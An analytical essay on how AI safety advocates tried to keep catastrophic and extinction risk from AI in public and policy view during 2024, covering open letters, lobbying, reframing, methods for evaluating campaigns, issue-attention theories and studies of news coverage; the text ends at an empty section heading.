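# Which 2024 AI Safety Communication Strategies Kept Catastrophic Risk Visible

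## How attention to AI risk fell in 2024 and what advocates tried

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk, or extinction risk, is the extreme case. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a study of British news coverage, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of it as an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future in which people survive but can never again choose their own course also counts under this definition. Those who worry about such outcomes mostly fear a system that its developers cannot control, or a person or state that uses a powerful system to kill on a large scale.

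People use the word "catastrophic" for very different AI risks. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, has applied it to misinformation, job disruption, bias and loss of privacy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) set her remarks beside other people's warnings of extinction. The harms Li named are real, but a newspaper could cover them every day without telling its readers that some of the people building AI think it might kill everyone.

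Catastrophic risk from AI was front-page news in 2023. Interest fell in 2024, then rose above its earlier level in 2025 and 2026. During the dip, groups that wanted governments to act campaigned in public, briefed officials in private, and connected the danger to things their audiences already cared about. It is hard to establish whether any of this kept the subject in view, because the revival coincided with new models, security incidents and resignations, most of which advocates did not arrange.

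### The peak in 2023

Attention to AI risk peaked with two open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. It cited propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times report, noted that Elon Musk had signed but that few people at the leading laboratories had. The signature count overstates how many people feared extinction. In Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile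 review of that year's alarm, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt observed that many signatories did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, dropped the demands and named only the worst case in its *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence of 22 words, the signatories called for the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI a "global priority", alongside threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The public list also includes Bill Gates and a sitting congressman, Ted Lieu. None of Meta's leaders signed, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction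 Statement Press Release* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message", and that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The statement succeeded in showing who was worried, but it did not commit the signatories to any action.

### What observers made of 2024

Commentators judged 2024 during the year or just after it, and most of them had a side in the argument. None of them counted articles or repeated a poll.

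In February the warnings still got a respectful hearing. The Axios column that mentioned Li also reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and it urged readers to pause over such remarks. By May the tone had changed. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* appeared in the week that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the CAIS statement, left the company. ("Doomer" is a usually unfriendly nickname for someone who warns that AI may destroy humanity.) The article said that people who thought it a crime to slow AI down now controlled much of the industry's money, and that doom scenarios looked far-fetched to a public that had got used to the limits of chatbots. The evidence for the claim about the industry was decent, but Axios offered none for the claim about the public, and it conceded that the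 doomers kept some footholds in Washington. The article is best read as a judgment about who was running the companies.

The columnist Tyler Cowen went further that month. In The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), a reprint from Bloomberg, he wrote that May 2024 would go down as the month "the AI safety movement died", having probably peaked with the pause letter. Cowen pointed to a Senate working group whose plans favoured research funding and an American lead over China, to stock markets at new highs, and to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter and had since published a model in which AI adds only modestly to world output. These examples suggest how lawmakers and investors were leaning, but they are weak evidence of how many people had heard of the risk, and Acemoglu's forecast of small economic gains implies that AI will be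 weak, not that it will be safe. Semafor's roundup of reactions to that month's international AI summit in Seoul included Cowen's column and the view of the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that the movement towards a global agreement was "faltering", with many countries absent.

Declarations that concern about AI risk was over were premature, and there were signs of this even in May. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in the same month as Sutskever, wrote in his resignation post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post received about 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Fifteen months later, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, called the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss".

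Axios and Cowen described a movement that the industry had overtaken, but Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt's *2024* that the movement had hurt itself by being too loud. Her evidence is a list of proposals that had grown stricter since the pause letter. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wanted licences for developers and criminal liability. The plan known as "Narrow Path" called for a pause of twenty years instead of six months. Several groups proposed limits on computing power that would have covered models already in use. In her telling, a backlash followed: an architect of the European Union's AI Act regretted its breadth, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, and the incoming Trump administration showed less patience with talk of doom.

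Weiss-Blatt has the sequence right, but her causal claim is weaker than she makes it. The European regret concerned legal uncertainty for companies, which a badly drafted law can produce whatever its motive. The California bill also had opponents with commercial reasons to fight it. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, a blog by a technology investor, pointed out that large technology companies either opposed the bill or lobbied hard to weaken it. Still, if Weiss-Blatt is right that advocates were asking for more in 2024, and through more organisations, then interest did not drop because they went quiet.

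Air Street Press offered a less dramatic explanation for the cooler debate. It argued that safety advocates "got a lot of what they wanted": Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes, and leading laboratories were giving them models to test before release. The most alarming predictions had also not come true, and companies had commercial and political reasons to sound cheerful. On that reading, some of the silence in 2024 reflected partial success, though Air Street Press conceded that the "most extreme voices" were still shut out.

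There were two smaller signs of cooling, one at an advocacy group and one in Congress. In 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that has long warned of extinction from AI, received more interview requests from the press than its staff could meet. Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that this demand "slackened somewhat" in 2024. That is one organisation's impression, without figures, but it comes from people who answered the requests. Ted Lieu, a congressman who had signed the CAIS statement, had once said he was "freaked out" by cutting-edge AI and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing a House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down. In Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he conceded that perhaps people should be scared of the most advanced models, but said that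 he could not legislate on fear alone and needed to know "what is the threat or the harm".

### Three approaches

An outside campaign is an attempt to change policy through public pressure, using protests, open letters, advertising, books and media appearances. MIRI committed to this approach in 2024, when it put policy and communications ahead of technical research. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) everywhere. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, expected legislators to pass strong enough laws only once they understood that a smarter-than-human system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children. She thought public demand would make regulation more likely and a blunt message would be more effective than a diplomatic one, though she admitted that the effect of particular channels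 was hard to measure. MIRI planned a book and a new website but left street protests to others, including PauseAI, a volunteer network. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI predicts that protests will raise awareness, recruit members and, because the subject is new, get good coverage even when they are small. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, its British branch argues that public pressure makes useful legislation more likely and that only deep public support can overcome industry lobbying.

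Inside lobbying means briefing, advising or placing staff with lawmakers and officials, mostly out of public view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that safety advocates had historically worked from jobs in laboratories, government and think tanks. In late 2023, CAIS and the Center for AI Policy each registered their first lobbyists, and each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year, according to Borderlon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. The lobbyists expected to build trust first and gain influence later. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Varun Krovi of the CAIS Action Fund explained that teaching lawmakers builds rapport because the teacher is not asking for a vote on any bill. The fullest account of the method is *The invisible side of AI governance* by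 Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). He contrasts the "bazooka", an adviser who delivers an urgent message whatever the official's priorities, with the "useful assistant", who helps with the official's current work and raises the larger danger once the official trusts them. About 70 percent of CeSIA's work is of this invisible kind. This approach can keep a few officials aware of a risk while the public hears nothing about it.

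Reframing means presenting AI risk in terms an audience already cares about, such as national security, rivalry with China, jobs or children. It is a choice of words more than a type of organisation, so groups that use it also appear under the other two headings. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, published a joint letter on licensing AI that addressed both present harms and emerging threats. Gladstone AI, a small company, wrote its plan for controlling advanced models under a federal contract and presented the issue as a matter of national security. More recently, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety, and that videos backed by such groups do not always mention the direst forecasts; some show how fast the technology is improving, or existing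 systems behaving in unexpected ways. Advocates hope that people unmoved by the risk of extinction will support, for a more immediate reason, measures that also reduce that risk. MIRI's criticism of "pragmatic" groups applies here. Duleba wrote that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give the public a "watered-down version". Even a fully successful campaign about children or China may leave people thinking about those issues rather than catastrophic risk.

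Few organisations kept to one approach. CAIS published the most famous public statement of 2023 and was lobbying Congress by the end of that year. PauseAI holds marches and also tells every volunteer to email and meet politicians. The Future of Life Institute publishes open letters and pays for softer videos, and its president, Max Tegmark, has spoken at a Senate forum on AI. Even MIRI names policymakers as its main audience and the general public as a way of reaching them. Charbel describes the inside and outside games as a spectrum and accepts a colleague's objection that outside pressure may have created the opportunities insiders used. A commenter who works in the same French circles doubted that CeSIA had caused the results it partly credited to itself, and Charbel largely conceded that attribution was uncertain. An organisation's record therefore usually doesn't show how well any one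 strategy worked. When an outcome followed both a protest and a briefing, it is unclear which of them mattered, if either did.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The resignations and the employees' letter of 2026 appear here as Lichtenberg dates them.

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; CAIS releases its statement on extinction.
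- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, then reinstates him.
- **May 2024:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI; governments meet in Seoul.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** President Trump takes office and rescinds Biden's order.
- **August 2025:** AI investors and executives back Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees with more than $100 million.
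- **Autumn 2025:** Activists hold hunger strikes aimed at AI laboratories; the Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence.
- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic limits its Mythos model to selected companies, an episode that Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts.
- **July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign a letter on pacing AI development.
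- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic.

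## How to judge whether a campaign kept a risk in view

Whether catastrophic risk stayed visible in 2024 depends partly on which measure an evaluator uses. A risk can drop off front pages while lawmakers are still drafting bills about it, and people can tell a pollster they worry about something they otherwise never think about. Evaluators should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, because almost any campaigner who searches afterwards will find some number that went up.

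### Choosing what to measure

| Outcome | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of coverage | Articles or broadcasts that mention catastrophic risk | Rises when all AI news grows |
| Share of coverage | Those items as a percentage of all AI coverage | Falls when other AI stories multiply, even if warnings are as common as before |
| Unprompted awareness | People who name AI when asked an open question about what could cause human extinction | Naming a danger is not the same as thinking it likely |
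| Prompted concern | People who say they are worried once a poll names the risk | Agreeing costs nothing, and the question may be the first they have heard of it |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the things people care about or vote on | Falls when some other problem gets worse |
| Lawmakers' statements | Speeches, questions and hearings that raise the risk | One committed member can produce most of them |
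| Enacted law | Statutes that address the risk | May come years later, or never mention the risk by name |

The volume of articles that mention catastrophic risk and their share of all AI coverage can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose newspapers print 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 200 of them mention catastrophic risk. The next year they print 3,000, and 300 mention it. Volume has risen by half, but share has fallen from 20 percent to 10 percent.

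Opinion measures can also diverge. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls on the environment. People had largely stopped naming pollution when asked an open question about the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. Mueller (1996), writing about American attitudes to foreign affairs, explains how this can happen. The standard question about the country's most important problem is "something of a contest", in which respondents pick one irritant from everything in the news. A recession could therefore push AI down that list without making people less afraid of it.

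News coverage influences public opinion, but an editor's choice of stories is poor evidence of what readers believe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) separates the intensity of an issue's coverage from its resonance, meaning how relevant the public thinks it is.

The right measure also depends on the strategy. The fair test of inside lobbying is what lawmakers later said and did, since private briefings can't be expected to produce headlines. An outside campaign should increase media coverage and unprompted awareness of the risk. Reframing is the hardest to judge, because a campaign about children and chatbots might win a law without changing any measure of attention to catastrophic risk.

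### What would have happened without the campaign

The counterfactual is the attention the risk would have received without the campaign. Evaluators can't observe it, so they estimate it from a similar place that had no campaign. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in the two places. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes a well-known example from economics. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, in February and again in November. They used the change in Pennsylvania to estimate how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the increase.

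The same arithmetic works for attention. Take two countries, A and B, with invented figures. Coverage of catastrophic risk starts at an index of 100 in each. Advocates campaign in A and not in B. A year later coverage stands at 55 in A and 40 in B:

(55 − 100) − (40 − 100) = −45 + 60 = 15

If A's coverage would otherwise have changed as B's did, the campaign kept it 15 points higher than it would have been and prevented a quarter of the expected loss. Looking only at A would make the campaign seem like a failure, because A's coverage still fell by almost half.

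Now suppose that a startling new model lifts coverage to 130 in both countries the following year. Advocates in A could not credit their campaign for the revival, because coverage in B rose to the same level without one. The baseline has to come from before the campaign. Both countries gained 30 points from the original 100, so the difference between them is zero. If we measured from the bottom of the dip instead, A would have gained 75 points and B 90, and the campaign would seem to have lowered A's coverage by 15 points, when A had only lost its earlier lead.

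All of this rests on an assumption called parallel trends. According to *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025), the change in the comparison group must capture every influence on the outcome except the treatment. This assumption is hard to meet for AI campaigns. Campaigners tend to go where interest is already strong, and that interest might have lasted without them. Their material also reaches people elsewhere. New Jersey's minimum wage did not apply in Pennsylvania, but people everywhere could read the 2023 pause letter. A campaign that reaches the comparison country will look less effective than it was.

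*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that "equal changes" can mean equal amounts or equal proportions, and that there is typically no logical reason to prefer either. The choice made no difference above because both countries started at 100. It would matter if A had started at 200 and fallen to 110, while B still fell from 100 to 40. If A would have lost 60 points without the campaign, as B did, it would have ended at 140, so the campaign did 30 points of harm. If A would have lost 60 percent, it would have ended at 80, so the campaign did 30 points of good. An evaluator who reports only one of these answers hides that the result depends on which meaning is chosen.

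### Four checks

Clean comparisons of this kind are rare in politics. Where one is missing, four checks can still rule out many bad claims.

The first is dose, or how much of the strategy people carried out. A tiny campaign that changed nothing is weak evidence against the strategy. If Congress ignored the two safety groups that registered lobbyists in late 2023, the reason may be their small budgets rather than lobbying itself. If attention changes a lot after a campaign that reached hardly anyone, something else probably caused the change.

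The change must also come after the campaign, although that alone proves little. The pause letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, so any jump in coverage that spring followed both. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the AI debate in Sweden, describes earlier research in which news about generative AI spiked with technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Campaigners have good reason to publish at such moments, so the spikes are harder to attribute. Weekly figures are better than annual ones because they can show a rise that began before the campaign.

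Specificity is whether the visibility of catastrophic risk itself changed, or only that of AI in general. *Setting the AI Agenda* also describes work by Nguyen, who grouped the risks in AI news under cybercrime and cyberwar, disinformation, surveillance and data bias, but not loss of human control. A count built on those categories could double in a year when no newspaper mentioned extinction. A poll question about whether people are "concerned about AI" has the same weakness.

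The last check is whether views or coverage of the risk also changed in places or audiences that the campaign missed. Survey experiments include this comparison because researchers decide at random who sees a message. But they measure the message's effect on people who have just read it, not whether it would reach them in ordinary life or stay with them for a month. A rougher comparison is with a related subject, such as AI and copyright, which safety groups mostly left alone. If stories about that subject grew as fast as stories about catastrophic risk, a general surge in AI news is a more likely cause than the campaign.

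Some checks count more than others. If people had too little exposure to a campaign, the result is inconclusive. If a good comparison group changed just as much, that is strong evidence that the campaign made little difference.

### Common errors

Advocacy groups usually report what they produced, such as meetings held, signatures collected and videos released. These figures measure activity, and a reader who mistakes them for effects will conclude that the busiest group was the most successful. The signatures on the pause letter, for example, show that the letter spread, but not how many people were still thinking about it in 2024.

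Groups also assess their own campaigns, often for an audience that includes donors. Their accounts are useful because a lobbyist may know which official asked for which paragraph. But a dated draft or testimony from the official is better evidence than the lobbyist's recollection.

Poll results from differently worded questions don't form a single trend. If 70 percent say they are "concerned about AI" one year and 40 percent say the next year that AI might end humanity (invented figures again), opinion may not have changed. Resources for the Future complained that pollsters repeat their questions less often and less regularly than researchers would like, so trend lines based on the same question tend to be short.

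Delay also makes a campaign hard to judge. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, called the link between advocacy and its results "elusive" and its impact often indirect. Tamarack Institute's *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a summary of their argument, adds that accidents matter as much as what the organisation does, and recommends a long horizon. That is sound advice, but it also lets advocates excuse any failure by saying the results will come later. To prevent this, they can write down beforehand what should change, and by when.

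Teles and Schmitt would resist much of this procedure. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes their view that evaluation is "a craft requiring judgment and tacit knowledge" and not a scientific method. They are probably right when funders are deciding whether an organisation deserves support. Whether a particular risk got more attention than it otherwise would have is a narrower question, and evidence can at least rule out some answers.

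### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

The most pessimistic theory for advocates comes from Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, an article about the environment that the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Anthony Downs thought that the public's sense of crisis mostly follows a cycle of rising interest and growing boredom, whatever is happening to the problem itself. He gave the cycle five stages:

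1. Before the public notices, conditions are already bad and some experts are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event brings alarm, along with enthusiasm about solving the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would take benefits away from someone, often from millions.
4. Some get discouraged, others suppress the thought or get bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem enters a long limbo with occasional returns of interest.

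Downs expected this cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, stresses Downs's reason for the last condition, that much of the public consumes news as entertainment. Catastrophic AI risk fits these conditions fairly well. Nobody has yet suffered the catastrophe, so daily life contains no reminder of it, and both users and companies benefit from the technology. A warning about the end of the world is exciting, but much less so after it has been repeated for a year with no new event behind it.

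Downs's theory predicts that attention would decline in 2024 by roughly the same amount with or without a campaign. For 2025 and 2026, it predicts attention below the 2023 peak but above the level before 2023, with short revivals. Downs also thought that parts of a faded problem may become attached to whatever issue dominates next, which gives reframing some chance of success. The prediction for 2024 fits what happened better than the prediction for 2025 and 2026, because interest later rose above its 2023 level. A defender could reply that Downs had slowly changing problems in mind, whereas AI systems improved enormously in those two years. That is reasonable, but it means the theory cannot explain the revival.

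Downs based his stages on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare before and after, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. That figure needs some care because their first "decade" covers under seven years and their last covers more than twelve. Measured as changes per year, activity in transport was lower after the peak than before it, though activity in defence and welfare was still higher. They also found that organisational activity peaked during the peak of public concern or just after it. An AI office that outlived the 2023 alarm may therefore owe more to that alarm than to anything advocates did in 2024.

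### Kingdon and the policy window

Advocates have a larger role in John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government, mostly about health and transport, and concluded that three things develop separately: attention to a problem, slowly developed solutions, and the politics that makes officials willing to act. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes these as streams. Major change becomes possible when all three meet in a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

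Attention can rise sharply in a day, but a workable proposal takes years of drafting, criticism and softening. Advocates therefore have to prepare before anyone is interested. In Kingdon's words, they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". One passage collected in *John W. Kingdon* reads, "The opportunity passes if the ready alternative is not available". According to the Commons Social Change Library, a resource for campaigners, a window of opportunity can open with a new problem, a change of government or a shift in the national mood, and can close when a crisis ends or when there is no single agreed proposal.

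Kingdon also compared these advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave, which Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes to mean that their surroundings matter more than their actions. Public campaigns may still help, since Kingdon thought that even a major event might not hold attention unless it reinforced a problem "already in the back of people's minds". On this view, a protest that changed nothing in 2024 could have made a security incident in 2026 more alarming. The idea is attractive to campaigners but hard to test.

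If Kingdon's theory is right, 2024 should look like a failure even for advocates who used it well, because their work would be drafts and contacts that few people saw. In 2025 and 2026, new models, incidents and a new administration should open some policy windows and close others. Groups with a bill ready should get further than groups with only a warning. This prediction is more about policy than headlines, so a prepared group might get a law passed without changing how much the public hears about extinction.

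Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether a metaphor this flexible can be defined precisely enough to identify causes. The danger is that an evaluator will decide in hindsight that the window was open if a bill passed and shut if it failed. An evaluator can avoid this by dating the window from the event rather than the bill, then comparing places that faced the same event with different amounts of preparation. If attention and legislation rose equally in both, the event explains the increase. If they rose more in the better-prepared places, Kingdon's account gains support. If attention fell less in 2024 where advocates had campaigned, with no event to help them, the advocates had more influence than either theory would suggest.

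## What the record of news coverage shows

Media accounts conflict on whether people were still talking about an AI apocalypse. Kurtz (2025) asked in an October Fox News column, *Apocalypse Now?*, why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI". Five months later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) assumed in the introduction to its podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that "we moved on" after the warnings of 2023. Neither source included a count of news coverage.

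An evaluator would want a monthly count, from 2023 to 2026, of articles in the same set of newspapers that connect AI with "extinction", "existential risk" or "superintelligence". No such published count has turned up, though anyone with access to a newspaper archive could make one.

The closest thing to a record of news coverage is a single search described in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a post on a University of Nottingham blog. On 8 June 2023, nine days after the CAIS statement, Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for articles containing both "existential risk" and AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with interest picking up from around 2017. The search is imprecise, since it misses articles that say AI might "wipe out humanity" and includes ones that call AI an existential risk to local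 newspapers. Repeating it every month would still have shown whether coverage fell in 2024, and by how much, but Nerlich ran it only once, near the peak.

### The climb to the 2023 peak

The rise in AI coverage is much better documented than the fall. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract calls the rise tenfold. Google searches for "AI" climbed at the same time, but search data don't show whether people were afraid of AI or wanted something else, such as help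 with an essay.

To find out whether the articles also expressed more worry, the team used software that labels sentences by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning, a risk or a crime. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent after it. Based on the monthly averages, the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to 377. Most of that increase came from the growth in AI news overall, since there would still have been about 317 such articles a month even if the share had stayed at 37.7 percent.

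Two annotators then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of that increase came from sentences about fraud, cheating and abuse. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent according to one annotator and from 16 to 30.5 percent according to the other. Some of those sentences were presumably about extinction, but a reference to "the dangers of AI" with no further detail could mean almost any harm.

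The growth may be somewhat exaggerated because Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. A bigger problem for judging 2024 is that their data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the CAIS statement.

For a more specific measure, two scholars writing in The Conversation gathered articles published between 1980 and 2023 in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post that used the words "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After they removed those about religion and entertainment, 9,380 articles remained that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was almost absent until 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more of these articles mentioned AI than nuclear war. Journalists use "apocalypse" loosely, so some of the AI articles may have been about jobs. Even so, this is the best sign that the 2023 boom in AI coverage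 included talk of catastrophe, not just stories about chatbots. The data end in December 2023, just before the period in dispute.

### How much of the coverage was about catastrophe

Catastrophe was a small part of news coverage of AI's harms, even with the 2023 peak included. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They started with 1.2 million links, kept those from national news outlets with a political-bias rating, and managed to download 42,853 articles. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they identified 16,312 that reported at least one negative effect of AI and sorted the effects into categories.

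| Category | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share was 6.7 percent in North America and 9.0 percent in Europe. It was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent).

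These percentages are shares of the articles that reported some harm. The 7.2 percent comes to about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3 percent of all the AI articles the team downloaded. Quoting 7.2 percent as a share of all AI coverage would more than double the actual share.

The existential category fits the subject fairly well, since it covers human extinction, loss of control and AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. But Allaham and colleagues put help with building chemical or biological weapons under content safety, so their figure leaves out one of the main routes to mass death. GPT-4o's sorting was also imprecise. Its overall accuracy score across categories was 0.60 out of 1, and in a check of 1,060 effects it put 14.6 percent in a plainly wrong category. The team kept only categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the cases that human readers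 had identified. Many paywalled articles are missing too. I would be surprised if better sorting raised the figure from 7 percent to 30, but a difference of two points between regions is too small to conclude much from.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a companion study by the same three researchers, shows how much the choice of category can change such a number. It covered six countries over the same months but used a different list of risks. It put 20.0 percent of American articles on AI harms under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", three times the North American figure for existential risk. The difference reflects a broader category, not greater worry among newspapers. The category combines human extinction, which right-leaning outlets tended to cover, with chatbots whose guardrails break easily, which left-leaning outlets tended to cover. GPT-4o sorted this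 category almost perfectly, so the 20.0 percent figure is more accurate than the one for existential risk, but its breadth makes it less useful here.

Opinion pages in Sweden had a similar balance. *Setting the AI Agenda* examined 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading newspapers up to October 2023. It classified 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 32 as having no central argument about risk, and 11 as about long-term risk, which it defined as hypothetical or existential. All three groups grew after ChatGPT's launch, but articles on short-term risk grew most. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles, and no politician or campaigning organisation wrote any. The numbers are so small that a change in how often this one professor writes could look like a national trend.

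### How the catastrophic share can shrink while AI-risk coverage grows

Coverage of AI risk in general did not fall after 2023. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a finance paper, measured the share of Wall Street Journal articles that concerned AI risk of any kind. The share rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022.

Ordinary harms from AI give reporters new events to cover. Any scam, lawsuit or fake video can be a story, and these become more common as more people use AI. TIME reported that recorded incidents of malicious use, above all scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Catastrophic risk doesn't provide such events, so reporters usually need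 someone to say something new about it, through a letter, a resignation or a book.

Allaham and colleagues found about 4,130 articles that reported economic risks and 1,180 that reported existential risk. If the number reporting economic risks doubled through new articles that mentioned no other harm, the share reporting existential risk would fall from 7.2 to 5.8 percent, even with the same 1,180 articles.

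Coverage of harms as a whole can lose share in the same way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and notes on the monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If catastrophic risk is also a shrinking part of the coverage of harms, its share of AI news falls for both reasons. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examined 22,230 articles from ten technology outlets up to July 2024. It found that business, investment and regulation had gained prominence in recent years, and that the tone of coverage was generally positive.

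The OECD's numbers also need care because they don't measure the amount of coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor counts events, each of which is a cluster of articles about the same happening. An event counts once whether it fills front pages for a week or appears in a single newspaper. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain share over time, some lose it and others come and go. A single total is therefore a poor guide to any one danger, and an incident monitor is likely to miss much of the discussion of a future disaster.

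### Which records could show a fall in 2024

No published record of news coverage both separates catastrophic risk from other AI harms and compares 2023 with 2024. Testing the claim that this risk faded from the news in 2024 would require both.

| Record | Period | Separates catastrophic risk? | Compares 2023 with 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerlich | 2005 to June 2023 | Yes, by search phrase | No |
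| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | No | No |
| The Conversation | 1980 to 2023 | Roughly, by the word "apocalypse" | No |
| *Setting the AI Agenda* | 2000 to October 2023 | Roughly, as "long-term risk" | No |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 to October 2024 | Mostly | No, the main results pool all years |
| *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* | 2016 to 2025 | No | Yes |
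| OECD monitor | Continuing | No | Yes |

An advocate would most like to quote the Wall Street Journal series, because it rises throughout the supposed dip. But it fails the specificity check, since it counts all kinds of AI risk together. The 7 percent figure doesn't prove a sceptic's claim that the warnings had failed, because a single average over almost three years cannot show a decline.

The gap between Europe and North America is also not evidence that European campaigns worked, because there is no baseline from before the campaigns and the gap may reflect which outlets were free to read. Allaham and colleagues' articles have dates, so splitting the existential category by year and country would be an easy way to get a first answer for 2022 to 2024.

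The revival is even harder to measure in newspapers, because none of the counts extends to September 2026. That month, one researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Press requests and company reports

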